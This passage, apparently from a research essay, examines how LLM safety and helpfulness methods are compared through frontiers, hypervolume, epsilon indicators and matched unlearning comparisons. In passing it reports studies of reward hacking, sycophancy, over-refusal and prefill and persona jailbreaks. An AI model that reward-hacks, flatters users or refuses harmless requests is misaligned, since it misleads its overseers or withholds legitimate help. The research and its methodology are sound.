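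All of these re-rankings also use runs that were chosen by F1 score. With a safety floor of 90, the researchers might have chosen a BCT run with slightly lower safety and better helpfulness. With a helpfulness floor of 88, they might have found a mild BCT or DPO run that was safer than ACT.

To stop a model from over-refusing, developers usually add training examples of harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues also left these out, to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that suitable data would fix the over-refusal. If so, adding it could improve BCT more than it improves training on stale data, because BCT has more helpfulness to recover.

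### Rule Based Rewards

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), broke the desired behaviour down into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of a response, and a weighted sum of these estimates becomes a reward. During reinforcement learning, the researchers added this to an ordinary helpfulness reward.

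They compared the resulting model with two others. One had only the helpfulness training, and the other was also trained on safety data in which people had rated possible responses. Members of the team judged responses from all three without knowing which model produced them.

| Human evaluation | Safety | Helpfulness | F1-style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
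| Human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The new method has the best F1-style score, and the model with no safety data comes second. The model trained on human safety data comes last, although it is the only one that never gave an unsafe response. If the minimum safety score were 99, it would be the only model left.

With a weighted score, the helpfulness-only model ranks first in the human evaluation at safety weights up to 0.24, Rule Based Rewards ranks first from 0.24 to 0.82, and the model trained on human safety data ranks first above 0.82. In the paper's automated evaluation, which uses a larger set of internal prompts, Rule Based Rewards ranks first over a narrower range, from 0.29 to 0.67. Rule Based Rewards is therefore best for most moderate safety weights, and the F1-style score agrees with many other reasonable rules about which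 model is best. The rules disagree more about which model is worst. In the human evaluation, the worst model changes from the human-data model to the helpfulness-only model at a safety weight of 0.68.

The safety percentages in the human evaluation probably cover answers to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which raises every model's score because answers to harmless requests are nearly always safe. The test had 70 harmful requests that called for a refusal and 283 harmless ones. No whole number of responses out of 70 gives 93.64%, the figure for the helpfulness-only model, so the percentage must cover a larger set. Mu and colleagues define the measure as the percentage of responses without disallowed content, which suggests that the larger set includes the answers to harmless requests.

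The published percentages imply about 22 unsafe responses out of 353 from the helpfulness-only model and 10 from Rule Based Rewards. If all of these were answers to the 70 harmful requests, the safety scores would be about 69 and 86, and human safety data would stay at 100. The F1-style scores would then be about 81 for the helpfulness-only model, 91 for Rule Based Rewards and 92 for human safety data. The helpfulness-only model would drop from second place to last, and the other two would be nearly tied. The weight on safety at which human safety data takes the lead would fall from 0.82 to about 0.47.

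The paper's results on public prompts support this reading. The researchers measured safety only on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and helpfulness on 198 harmless prompts from XSTest. The F1-style scores are 81.7 for helpfulness training alone, 97.6 for human safety data and 97.7 for Rule Based Rewards. The last two swap places at a safety weight of 0.51. On these prompts, Rule Based Rewards is clearly better than no safety training, but whether it beats human safety data depends on the weight.

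A perfect score on 70 harmful requests also doesn't prove that a model meets a safety floor of 99. A model that fails on 4% of such requests would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 70.

Each method could also have produced other models. When Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of prompts calling for refusal to prompts calling for an answer, the models trained with Rule Based Rewards showed a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Their first run with human safety data produced a model that scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. They found that the rating data had too few examples of unnecessary refusals with low ratings, and corrected it. A stronger correction might have produced a more helpful model than the one they published. For the automated scores, the researchers avoided one source of luck by averaging five checkpoints, or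 saved versions, from near the end of training instead of choosing the best one.

### When every configuration lies near one line

In the agent study, by contrast, every configuration's scores are public. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained models that act through tools over several steps. The test, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a drug but doesn't give the new dose. A safe agent asks for it instead of guessing. An evaluator model scores each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 3.

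Plaut used DPO to train four open-weight models for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one and then the other (in both orders), and for both at once. Each variant was trained with β values of 0.05 and 0.1, three random seeds, and training data scored by one or the other of two evaluators. Plaut then tested each model with the evaluator that hadn't scored its training data, to check that the model hadn't just learned the first evaluator's quirks.

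For each trained model, Plaut plotted the change in safety against the change in helpfulness from its starting model. The points lie near a downward-sloping line with an R² of 0.77, so the line accounts for 77% of the variation. In a least-squares fit to the published scores, helpfulness falls by about 0.92 points for each point of safety gained.

If all the points were exactly on that line, a weighted score with an exchange rate of 0.92, or a safety weight of 0.48, would rank them equally. At any higher weight the safest configuration would win, and at any lower weight the most helpful one would. Averaging the real scores over the four starting models and both evaluators gives almost this result.

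| Training | Safety (0–3) | Helpfulness (0–3) | Safety weights at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, β = 0.05 | 1.48 | 2.21 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Safety, then helpfulness, β = 0.1 | 2.05 | 1.83 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Safety only, β = 0.05 | 2.39 | 1.48 | Above 0.50 |
| Both at once, β = 0.05 | 2.13 | 1.67 | None |

Helpfulness training ranks first at a weight of 0.35, and safety training ranks first at 0.55. Even where the combination of the two ranks first, it leads by only a few hundredths of a point. Any ranking of these configurations by a single score would therefore depend mostly on the chosen weight.

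The scoring itself doesn't create the line. Plaut collected attempts from 27 models to make training data, and the two scores were almost unrelated across the attempts in the resulting datasets, with an R² of 0.01. Some of those models, such as GPT-5.1, scored well on both, which an agent can do, for example, by looking up the missing information before it acts. Training the four models on both scores at once still didn't teach them to do this. That may be because few pairs of attempts differed enough on the combined score, so the joint training had much less data than the other variants.

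The trade-off also differs between starting models. Fitting each one separately gives a loss of 0.67 to 0.84 points of helpfulness per point of safety, so the safety weight at which the configurations tie ranges from 0.40 to 0.46. Plaut studied only DPO, on one benchmark and with four fairly small models, so another method could still produce agents well above the line, which would score higher than these configurations at a wide range of weights.

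### How later consistency training studies chose their models

Three 2026 studies return to consistency training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, do not pick a best run. They applied BCT and ACT to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, using one learning rate and three passes through the data. Their main measure is the share of runs in which the misbehaviour decreased. ACT reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, in all 20 runs. ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, and on average sycophancy became 18.8 percentage points more common. BCT reduced sycophancy in 7 of 20.

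The results cover all the included runs, so they don't favour a method for having one lucky run. However, the single learning rate may suit one method better than the other. The sycophancy results don't contradict the earlier ones. Africa and Mani point out that their models were already sycophantic before consistency training, so the answers the models learned to copy were often bad, whereas Irpan and colleagues started from models that usually behaved well on plain prompts.

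*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares BCT and ACT with two new methods, AttCT and MLPCT. AttCT matches where the model directs its attention, and MLPCT matches the outputs of an intermediate step in each layer. The paper reports one main score for each threat, and the best method depends on the threat. AttCT has the best result on one sycophancy test and ACT on another. BCT is the only method that works against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer to get it to comply.

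In another of their tests, the attacker fills the prompt with facts about a person such as Hitler until the model speaks as that person. BCT and MLPCT both stop this completely, so they tie on how often the model adopts the identity. They differ on a second score because MLPCT, unlike BCT, also makes the model behave worse with harmless figures.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether training against one threat helps with others. In a summary of the paper, they say they "cherry-picked the strongest within-threat interventions". This is also a selection metric, and it favors success against one threat regardless of side effects. One side effect they found was that using BCT to keep a model calm after repeated rejection made it worse at refusing jailbreaks. Their results therefore describe how the strongest interventions transfer, and milder versions might transfer differently.

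*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) changes BCT so that the model writes its own answers to the disguised prompt during training, and a frozen copy that sees the plain prompt scores each word or part of a word. This reduced the average rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for ordinary BCT. Ordinary BCT also lowered scores on some of the paper's three capability tests, which cover science, mathematics and following instructions. Its mathematics score fell by 28 points. The new version largely avoided these losses.

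A method that leads on both safety and capability wins whatever weight each score gets, but the three capability tests contain no harmless requests that look dangerous, so they can't measure over-refusal. For example, after jailbreak training on Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT scored 85.4% on MMLU and stale data scored 84.9%. If MMLU were the helpfulness score, BCT would lead on both safety and helpfulness and win under every usual rule. On the harmless requests, however, stale data leads by almost ten points.

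## Showing the whole trade-off and comparing two frontiers

A plot of every configuration lets readers apply their own floor or weight and see whether two methods' frontiers cross, which a table of picked models does not. The plot can still mislead because noise and the way the points are joined affect where a frontier appears to lie.

### Drawing a frontier from a sweep

The plot should include every run, including failed ones, so that readers can see how widely the researchers searched and where a method has gaps. *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery*, which covers the Arabic study's runs, describes training methods by how they move a model on this kind of plot. Mixed training reached 90–93% refusal of unsafe prompts, with 14–23% refusal of harmless ones, only after careful tuning of the mixture, its ordering and the stopping point. A plot of only the final models would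 not show how much tuning this took.

The next step is to use validation data to find the undominated configurations. The luck that inflates the best score in a sweep can also create a false frontier. If 27 configurations are equally good and the errors in their two scores are independent, about 3.9 will be undominated on average by chance (the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/27), and the plot will show a trade-off that doesn't exist.

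Researchers should therefore plot the test scores of all the chosen models. Some models will be worse than others on both scores, but they should stay in the plot, because removing them would mean using the test data to choose models.

Each point needs error bars on both axes, and their sizes often differ. If a model scores 88 on 1,000 attacks and 87 on 250 harmless requests, the standard errors are about 1.0 and 2.1 points. Separate 95% intervals on the two axes together contain the true pair of scores only about 90% of the time when the errors are independent, so a joint 95% claim needs intervals of about 97.5% on each axis. Researchers can check how stable the frontier is by resampling the prompts many times and counting how often each configuration remains undominated.

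The last decision is how to join the points on each frontier. In the six-configuration example used earlier, method A has models with safety and helpfulness scores of (98, 72), (92, 80) and (80, 88), and method B has (95, 70), (88, 87) and (70, 96). With a safety floor of 92, A's best model scores 80 on helpfulness and B's scores 70. A straight line between B's two safest models would put B at 77.3 and shrink A's lead from ten points to under three, even though nobody has trained a B model with those scores.

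A frontier drawn as a staircase shows, at each safety level, the highest helpfulness score among the models that are at least that safe. As the required safety level rises, the line stays flat until the most helpful model no longer qualifies, then drops to the score of the next best one that does. Joining two models with a straight line instead is justified only if someone would deploy a random mixture of them. Some methods create intermediate models by averaging the weights of two trained ones, but researchers have to test those models before plotting them.

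### Frontiers from repeated seeds

Repeating a whole sweep with several seeds gives a staircase for each seed. In *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, Fonseca and Fleming (1996) proposed describing such results by their typical performance, similar to a median. A sweep "attains" a pair of scores if at least one of its models matches or beats both. The median attainment surface is the outer edge of the region of score pairs that at least half the sweeps attain.

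Suppose researchers train one method at a strong and a weak setting, using three seeds for each. The first seed gives (94, 70) and (84, 88), the second (90, 76) and (82, 90), and the third (96, 66) and (88, 82). The table shows the best helpfulness available at each safety floor.

| Safety floor | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 88 | 90 | 82 | 88 |
| 84 | 88 | 76 | 82 | 82 |
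| 88 | 70 | 76 | 82 | 76 |
| 90 | 70 | 76 | 66 | 70 |
| 94 | 70 | None | 66 | 66 |
| 96 | None | None | 66 | None |

The last column gives the median surface. Someone who repeats the sweep and needs a safety score of 88 can typically expect a helpfulness score of about 76. The lowest value in each row gives a cautious surface, which all three seeds attained, but three seeds are too few to estimate reliably how bad an unlucky run could be.

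Averaging each setting over its seeds makes the trade-off look better. The strong setting averages (93.3, 70.7) and the weak one (84.7, 86.7), but no run in the three sweeps reached either pair, because in this example a seed that makes a model safer also makes it less helpful. The averages are still accurate estimates of each score taken separately.

Surfaces describe what happens when someone trains the full sweep again and picks from it, but a developer who will train only one configuration needs to know how that configuration's scores vary.

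### Dominance over a range, and the distance from it

The strongest claim about two frontiers is that one weakly dominates the other. If they cross, one can still dominate over part of the range. In the six-configuration example, A dominates at any safety floor above 88 that B can meet, while only B has a model with helpfulness above 88. A paper can report both facts without choosing a weight.

The additive epsilon indicator measures how far one frontier is from dominating another. It is the smallest number of points that someone would have to add to both scores of every A model for A to weakly dominate B:

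I(A, B) = max over b in B of [min over a in A of max(s_b − s_a, h_b − h_a)]

For each B model, the formula finds the A model that falls least short of it, then takes the largest of these shortfalls. A's (98, 72) beats B's (95, 70) by at least 2 points on both scores, so the shortfall is −2. A's (92, 80) is 7 points short of B's (88, 87) on helpfulness, and A's (80, 88) is 8 points short of B's (70, 96). So I(A, B) is 8. In the other direction, the shortfalls are 3, 4 and 1, so I(B, A) is 4.

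Zitzler and colleagues define this indicator, which adds to the scores, and a version that multiplies them. A value of zero or less in one direction means that one frontier weakly dominates the other, and positive values in both directions mean that neither does. A positive value also measures how far a frontier falls short of weakly dominating the other.

The indicator is less useful for ranking frontiers that cross. A's 8-point shortfall comes from failing to match a model that is unsafe 30% of the time, so B's smaller shortfall doesn't necessarily make B better. If we keep only models with safety scores of at least 90, I(A, B) is −2 and I(B, A) is 10. The indicator also counts a point of safety as equal to a point of helpfulness. Each pair of methods needs two values, one in each direction, so comparing five methods produces 20 numbers.

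### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarizes each method in one number. With two scores, it is the area between the staircase and a reference point, which is a pair of scores that every useful model should beat. This is the total area covered by the rectangles drawn from the reference point to each model, counting overlaps once.

Changing the reference point reverses the result, even though the models are the same. From (0, 0), A's area is 98 × 72 + 92 × 8 + 80 × 8 = 8,432 and B's is 8,776, so B leads by 4%. From (85, 60), A's area is 13 × 12 + 7 × 8 = 212 and B's is 151, so A leads by 40%.

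Slicing the area by safety floor makes the reversal easier to understand. Each slice's height is the helpfulness of the most helpful model that meets the floor, minus the reference helpfulness. Hypervolume therefore adds up the threshold rule's results over every floor above the reference, with equal weight on each floor. The table shows how much each range of floors adds to the leading method's advantage.

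| Safety floor | Leader | Lead from (0, 0) | Lead from (85, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 70 | B | 560 | Not counted |
| 70 to 80 | A | 10 | Not counted |
| 80 to 88 | B | 56 | 21 |
| 88 to 92 | A | 40 | 40 |
| 92 to 95 | A | 6 | 6 |
| 95 to 98 | A | 216 | 36 |
| **Overall** | | **B by 344** | **A by 61** |

Most of B's gains when measuring from (0, 0) come from floors of 70 or lower, which few developers would choose. A also gains 216 points from the three floors that only A can meet, because the calculation gives B a helpfulness score of zero there. The calculation from (85, 60) gives B a helpfulness score of 60 at those floors, so A gains only 36 points from them.

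So the reference point acts as a weighting, like the w in a weighted score. If the helpfulness reference stays at 60, the lead switches from B to A when the safety reference rises above 65.5. A paper that reports hypervolume should give the reference point and the reason for it. The lowest acceptable scores are a sensible choice if the researchers set them before the sweep. If they used the worst scores in the sweep instead, one broken run could move the reference and change the winner.

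Hypervolume has two advantages over an F1-style score. It uses the whole frontier, and changing the units of one score doesn't change the ranking as long as the reference point changes too. But adding a configuration never reduces the area, so a method with more trials has an advantage, and lucky scores inflate the area.

### What single-set indicators cannot show

Hypervolume is a single-set indicator, since it assigns a number to one frontier without using any other. Zitzler and colleagues prove that no finite list of single-set indicators, combined by any rule, can identify exactly the pairs in which frontier A is better than frontier B, meaning that A weakly dominates B and the two are not identical. This holds when there are at least two scores, the scores can take any real values, and a frontier can contain any number of models. It also holds when the scores are restricted to a set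 that contains an open box, so limiting them to between 0 and 100 doesn't avoid the problem.

The proof starts with a downward-sloping line. No point on it dominates another, so every set of points on the line is a possible frontier. If two different frontiers had identical indicator values, any rule based on those values would have to treat them alike, even though some third frontier always relates differently to each. Every frontier would therefore need its own list of values. But a line has more subsets than there are finite lists of real numbers, so the frontiers can't all have different lists.

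Real sweeps don't meet all of these conditions, because they contain a limited number of models. Zitzler and colleagues show that one indicator is then enough in principle, since it can interleave the digits of all the scores. A single model with scores of 98 and 72 would get something like 9782. Anyone could recover the two scores from that number and check for dominance, but the size of the number has no useful meaning.

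A second theorem covers indicators that people would want to use. If one model weakly dominates another exactly when it is at least as high on every indicator, there must be at least as many indicators as scores, even if each method has only one model. Safety and helpfulness therefore require at least two indicators, and the two scores themselves are enough.

If A has a larger hypervolume than B, then B doesn't weakly dominate A, but A might dominate B or the two might cross. Zitzler and colleagues knew of no other single-set indicator that supports this conclusion whenever A is better than B. Many other indicators don't support it at all. For example, a frontier can have more models, or more evenly spaced ones, and still be worse everywhere.

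### Learned fronts in PARM and CAGE

Two recent papers on steering language models report hypervolume as a main result. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses a single reward model to influence each word it writes. The user sets weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reward model, trained on many different weights, steers the output to match. A competing method, GenARM, trains a separate reward model for each goal, and another, MOD, fine-tunes a separate language model for each goal and blends their predictions.

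Changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness gives a new point on the plot without new training. Lin and colleagues tested 11 weightings, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, and called the resulting curve a learned Pareto front. Comparing such curves gives much better evidence than comparing one model per method, because readers can see the range of trade-offs each method offers.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats each goal as a player in a game, where each player decides how hard to push the model towards the words it prefers. The paper compares this method, CAGE, with the same three rivals, using the same starting model (Alpaca-7B) and prompts from the same dataset.

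| Method | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | 89.96 | 114.05 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 110.66 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 102.64 |
| CAGE | – | 261.26 |

The second paper ranks the three older methods in exactly the opposite order. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Chen and colleagues used eight weight settings instead of 11 and limited answers to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 1,024. They also trained MOD with its original settings, whereas Lin and colleagues trained it with the settings they used for GenARM. Neither paper gives the coordinates of its reference point, so readers can't check how much of the difference comes from the choice of point. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so there is no obvious default point either.

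The changes among CAGE's rivals are too small to explain its lead, and CAGE also leads when the methods steer a 65-billion-parameter model. But the size of the lead is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe it as an improvement of more than 200%, while their figures give 129% to 155%, and any such percentage depends on the reference point.

The choice of weights probably matters a great deal too. Chen and colleagues also tested CAGE+, a version that needs less compute, which scored 176.60 in the main comparison. When they varied its settings, using weights spaced 0.2 apart, all six alternatives scored between 233 and 275. The default setting is unlikely to be that much worse than the settings on either side of it. More likely, the second set of weights reached further towards the ends of the frontier, which would add area without improving the method.

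A total can also hide where a method loses. In a test with three goals (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), CAGE's hypervolume was 7.26 and GenARM's was 7.17, but GenARM was ahead by 0.28 when helpfulness had no weight. Chen and colleagues report this breakdown, which is more useful than the total to someone who knows which goals matter. They also report that CAGE took 67 seconds per prompt and PARM took 14, a difference that the axes don't show.

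Both papers also report the mean inner product, which is the average score when each output is judged by the weights the user requested. In Lin and colleagues' results, GenARM had the second-largest area but the lowest mean inner product of the four methods tested. GenARM could produce good trade-offs, but they apparently weren't the ones users requested.

### A frontier claim without rival sweeps

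*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) claims that its method is the only one tested that "shifts the frontier outward". BSO is a family of training losses similar to DPO. Its setting C controls how strongly training penalizes unsafe answers, and its setting λ gives extra weight to pairs in which the better answer is safe and the worse one is unsafe.

The main comparison doesn't support a claim about frontiers. It plots BSO against ordinary fine-tuning and three safety training methods, without varying the settings of any of these baselines. What the paper calls the baselines' trade-off frontier runs from one method to the next, so it doesn't show how any one of them would perform at other settings. Nguyen and colleagues did vary BSO's settings, testing eight values of C and six of λ on the smaller of their two starting models, for a total of 13 configurations because the two sweeps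 share one. The data had only training and test sets, so they appear to have picked the best settings on the test prompts.

The results do support the narrower claim that BSO beat the particular rival models in a separate evaluation. That evaluation used the larger starting model, with another language model as the judge, and BSO scored highest on both helpfulness and safety. Any sensible rule for choosing between the models on those scores would therefore prefer BSO, but a rival method with different settings might still match it.

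The most important missing sweep is for SafeDPO, which Nguyen and colleagues prove is a special case of BSO. A fully tuned BSO can't do worse than SafeDPO on the tuning data, so readers need to know how much the extra flexibility adds when SafeDPO is tuned too. Training took about 20 minutes per run on the smaller model, so thirteen runs of SafeDPO would have taken roughly four and a half hours on one GPU, plus testing time.

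### Seven methods compared by their curves

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) gives a better example of comparing methods by their frontiers. The researchers studied how to teach a model something useful without side effects on its behaviour elsewhere. They had only a small set of examples of good behaviour, which didn't cover the situations where the side effects appeared.

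In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medical questions. This was a controlled test case for any behaviour that is wanted in one setting and harmful in others. One axis of the plot showed how often the model gave bad medical advice, which was the intended task, and the other showed how often it behaved well on general questions. In a second experiment, they trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong.

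The researchers compared seven methods, varying the strength of each where they could. The curves showed a consistent trade-off. Mixing the good examples into the training data didn't prevent the side effects, and giving those examples enough weight to prevent them made the model worse at the task. A fairly simple method gave the best results. It penalized the model when its word probabilities on the good examples drifted from the original model's, and it beat more sophisticated methods, including ones that constrain the model's internal representations.

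Reporting a single setting of the mixing method would have been misleading, because the method looks good at the task with a low weight and well behaved with a high one. Only the curve shows that raising the weight never produced a model as good as the penalty did.

Gradient projection appears as a single point because it has no obvious strength setting to vary. Readers can see whether another method's curve passes above that point, but they can't tell what other trade-offs gradient projection might offer. Results varied little between runs in the medical experiment, but the 95% intervals in the arithmetic experiment were wide, even for plain training on the task.

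The penalty's advantage over mixing may also depend on the data. The good examples came from a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, and some of the preferred answers were good only compared with the rejected ones. Mixing teaches the model to copy these answers, while the penalty uses them only to keep the model close to its original behaviour. In the medical experiment, mixing worked better with a more diverse set of safety examples. A full curve shows what a method can do across its settings, but only with the training data used.

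### Who should choose from the frontier

One objection to publishing frontiers is that readers still won't know which model to use. A developer can deploy only one model at a time, so a clear recommendation may be more helpful than a plot with 27 points per method.

But the right choice depends on facts researchers usually don't have, such as what share of a service's requests are harmful. In the six-configuration example, changing that share alone can switch the best choice from B to A, so reporting only one winner would lead some developers to the wrong configuration. Researchers should instead supply the scores needed to choose, and leave the choice to whoever can say how much each kind of error matters.

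This reply is weaker when readers can't say how they would weigh the two scores either. Researchers can then recommend a default model and state the weight or floor they used to pick it, as long as they also publish the other points. Similarly, when some tests are too expensive to run on a whole sweep, researchers can run them on two or three models spread along the frontier to see whether those results also depend on which model is picked.

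A single score is still reasonable in several situations. A developer who has a defensible estimate of how bad each kind of error is should weight the score accordingly. If one method weakly dominates the other, any sensible score ranks them correctly or ties them, so a paper can report a familiar one. An automatic search also needs a single score to choose the next configuration, although the researchers should save both underlying scores for every run to draw the frontier afterwards.

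Reporting one score can also be enough when the other barely changes, as in most of the sycophancy runs of the consistency training study. But researchers can know this only after measuring both scores for every configuration.

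## Comparing methods at the same level of helpfulness

In the consistency training results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT was 6.9 points safer but 9.6 points less helpful than training on stale data. A matched comparison removes the difference in helpfulness. Researchers adjust each method until its model answers the same share of harmless requests, say 85%, and then compare the models on safety alone. They repeat this at other levels, such as 75% and 90%, because the safer method may change with the level.

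A threshold rule that sets a minimum helpfulness score is similar to matching, but the models it selects can exceed the minimum by different amounts, while matching tries to bring every model to the same score. Researchers can also match methods on safety and compare helpfulness, which makes more sense when a developer has a fixed safety requirement.

### Ways to reach the same level

The most direct way to compare methods at the same level of helpfulness is to sweep the training settings more densely, because every model compared is then one that the method produced. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) varies the weight its training gives to preserving other knowledge, and plots how much each model forgets against how useful it remains. The choice of which setting to vary matters because raising the learning rate or the weight on forgetting also makes a model forget more, but often breaks it,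 according to the paper.

Interpolating between finished runs takes less compute. In the six-configuration example, A has a model with scores of (92, 80), where the first number is safety and the second is helpfulness. B has no model with a helpfulness of 80, but a straight line between its models at (95, 70) and (88, 87) gives a safety of about 90.9 there, so A leads by 1.1 points. At a helpfulness of 87, B scores 88 for safety, and the line between A's neighbouring models gives 81.5. The two methods' lines cross at a helpfulness of about 81. Interpolated scores are estimates, so a lead as small as 1.1 points is mainly a reason to train a B model with a helpfulness near 80 and measure its safety.

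Some methods have a strength setting that users can change after training. For instance, a filter that gives each request a danger score blocks fewer harmless requests when its cutoff is higher. Researchers can adjust these settings to match the methods' helpfulness as closely as the test prompts allow, without any further training.

A fine-tuned model usually has no such setting, but mixing its weights with the original model's can provide one. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model that lost some of its earlier abilities during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Averaging the weights from before and after that training gave a better frontier than any other remedy tested.

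### Unlearning with control

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) builds a matched comparison from weight mixing, called "unlearning with control". The paper uses TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. A model first learns about all 200, then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

They measured memory by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. If it needs the first 20%, the score is 80. They chose this from five candidate measures because it was the most robust to attacks on the unlearned models, such as briefly retraining them on the deleted facts.

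To match the methods, they mixed each trained model with the original:

mixed weights = (1 − a) × original weights + a × trained weights

At a = 0 the mixture is the original model, and at a = 1 it is the trained one. They looked for the largest a at which the mixture kept a set share of the original's extraction strength on authors it should remember. The share was 95% for Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B, the two models they tested. A larger a normally means more forgetting, so this shows roughly the most each method can forget while meeting the retention target. Retention fell fairly steadily as a increased, so they could find this a by repeatedly halving the range. They then compared the mixtures' extraction strength on the authors to be forgotten, where lower is better.

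The table shows scores, multiplied by 100, for Llama-2-7B when the task is to forget 5% of the authors. Before unlearning, the model scored 82.8 on the authors it should remember and 77.4 on those it should forget. The paper doesn't give unmatched scores for two of the methods.

| Method | Kept, unmatched | Still remembered, unmatched | Kept, matched | Still remembered, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
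| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 70.3 |
| Gradient difference | – | – | 74.3 | 33.9 |
| KL | 19.9 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 9.5 |
| PO | – | – | 77.2 | 55.0 |
| NPO | 49.9 | 8.9 | 72.1 | 11.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.1 | 40.3 |

Gradient difference and KL are both variants of gradient ascent. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on data the model should remember, and KL adds a penalty when the model's predictions on such data drift from the original model's. PO teaches the model to answer "I don't know". NPO resembles DPO but uses only the worse answer of each pair. RMU disturbs the model's internal representation of the unwanted text.

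Gradient ascent, KL and RMU all appear to remove the targeted knowledge completely when compared without matching, but gradient ascent and RMU also remove everything else the model knew. After matching, gradient ascent removes very little of the targeted knowledge, while KL removes most of it.

Researchers had often dismissed gradient ascent and its variants as ineffective. In this study, one of these three methods left the least memory in five of the six combinations of model and forget set, and NPO left the least in the sixth. Two of the five results came from plain gradient ascent on Phi-1.5, and they are less convincing than they appear. With the 5% forget set, its score on reworded versions of the answers fell only from 23.7 to 23.5. Wang, Han and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the exact wording.

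The variants' success came partly from tuning, not only from matching. The researchers tried eight weights for KL's penalty and chose 10. With a weight of 1, the matched KL model in the table would have scored 69.0 instead of 9.5. For NPO, they chose a weight of 20 and used it throughout. With a weight of 50, NPO would have scored 4.4 at about the same retention, beating KL. Even a matched comparison therefore depends on which configuration researchers pick from each sweep.

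The matching is also only approximate. The target was 90% of 82.8, or 74.5, and four of the six methods fall below it. Gradient ascent kept 5.7 points more than KL, which puts gradient ascent at a disadvantage. That difference probably explains only a small part of the 61-point gap in forgetting, but it would matter when comparing two close methods.

### Repeating the comparison at several levels

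Wang, Han and colleagues repeated the 5% experiment with other retention targets. The ranking of methods changed considerably on Llama-2-7B, although they say it stays the same. On Phi-1.5 it barely changed, and gradient ascent came first at every level. The table shows how much of the material meant to be forgotten remained after each method.

| Llama-2-7B | 40% target | 60% target | 90% target |
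|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 12.2 | 15.8 | 70.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.3 | 33.0 |
| KL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| PO | 21.2 | 36.8 | 54.9 |
| NPO | 18.9 | 28.1 | 11.6 |
| RMU | 20.7 | 33.2 | 40.0 |

Gradient ascent is third at the two lower targets and last at 90%. NPO rises from fourth to second. KL is first or tied for first at every target, so the main conclusion about it holds.

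Part of NPO's change occurs because mixing can't bring a model down to a retention target that the trained model already exceeds, since adding back the original weights generally raises retention. At the 40% target, NPO was compared at a higher level than the other methods because it kept about 65% of the original score, while they kept between 37% and 42%.

The NPO model also remembered less of the material it was meant to forget at the 90% target than at the 60% target, even though it kept more of its other knowledge. The 90% mixture would therefore have been the better choice for both targets. Either the runs differed in some way, or the method is wrong to assume that a larger a always makes the NPO model forget more.

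Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used unlearning with control, which two of them also worked on, to test their own method in *GRU*. Gradient rectified unlearning (GRU) modifies other unlearning methods. At each training step, it checks whether the update would make the model worse on data it should keep. If so, it removes the harmful part of the update and applies the rest.

They compared gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without GRU, after mixing each trained model with the original to restore 85%, 90% and 95% of the original's usefulness. They measured forgetting by testing statistically whether the model's answers differ from those of a model that never saw the deleted authors. The score is the logarithm of the test's p-value, so 0 is best and more negative numbers are worse. The table shows the results for Phi-1.5 when it had to forget 5% of the authors. The original model scored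 −28.8.

| Method | 85% kept | 90% kept | 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −22.0 | −28.1 | −28.1 |
| Gradient ascent with GRU | −8.6 | −15.2 | −18.8 |
| NPO | −15.7 | −20.1 | −25.0 |
| NPO with GRU | −9.5 | −12.9 | −14.0 |

GRU improves both methods at every level, and does so with the 10% forget set too. Within each column, all four models have the same usefulness score to two decimal places, so differences in usefulness can't explain the improvement. This is good evidence for GRU on Phi-1.5, much better than a single pair of picked models would have given.

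Which of the two GRU versions is better does depend on the level of helpfulness at which they are compared. Gradient ascent with GRU is slightly ahead at 85%, but NPO with GRU is ahead at 90% and 95%.

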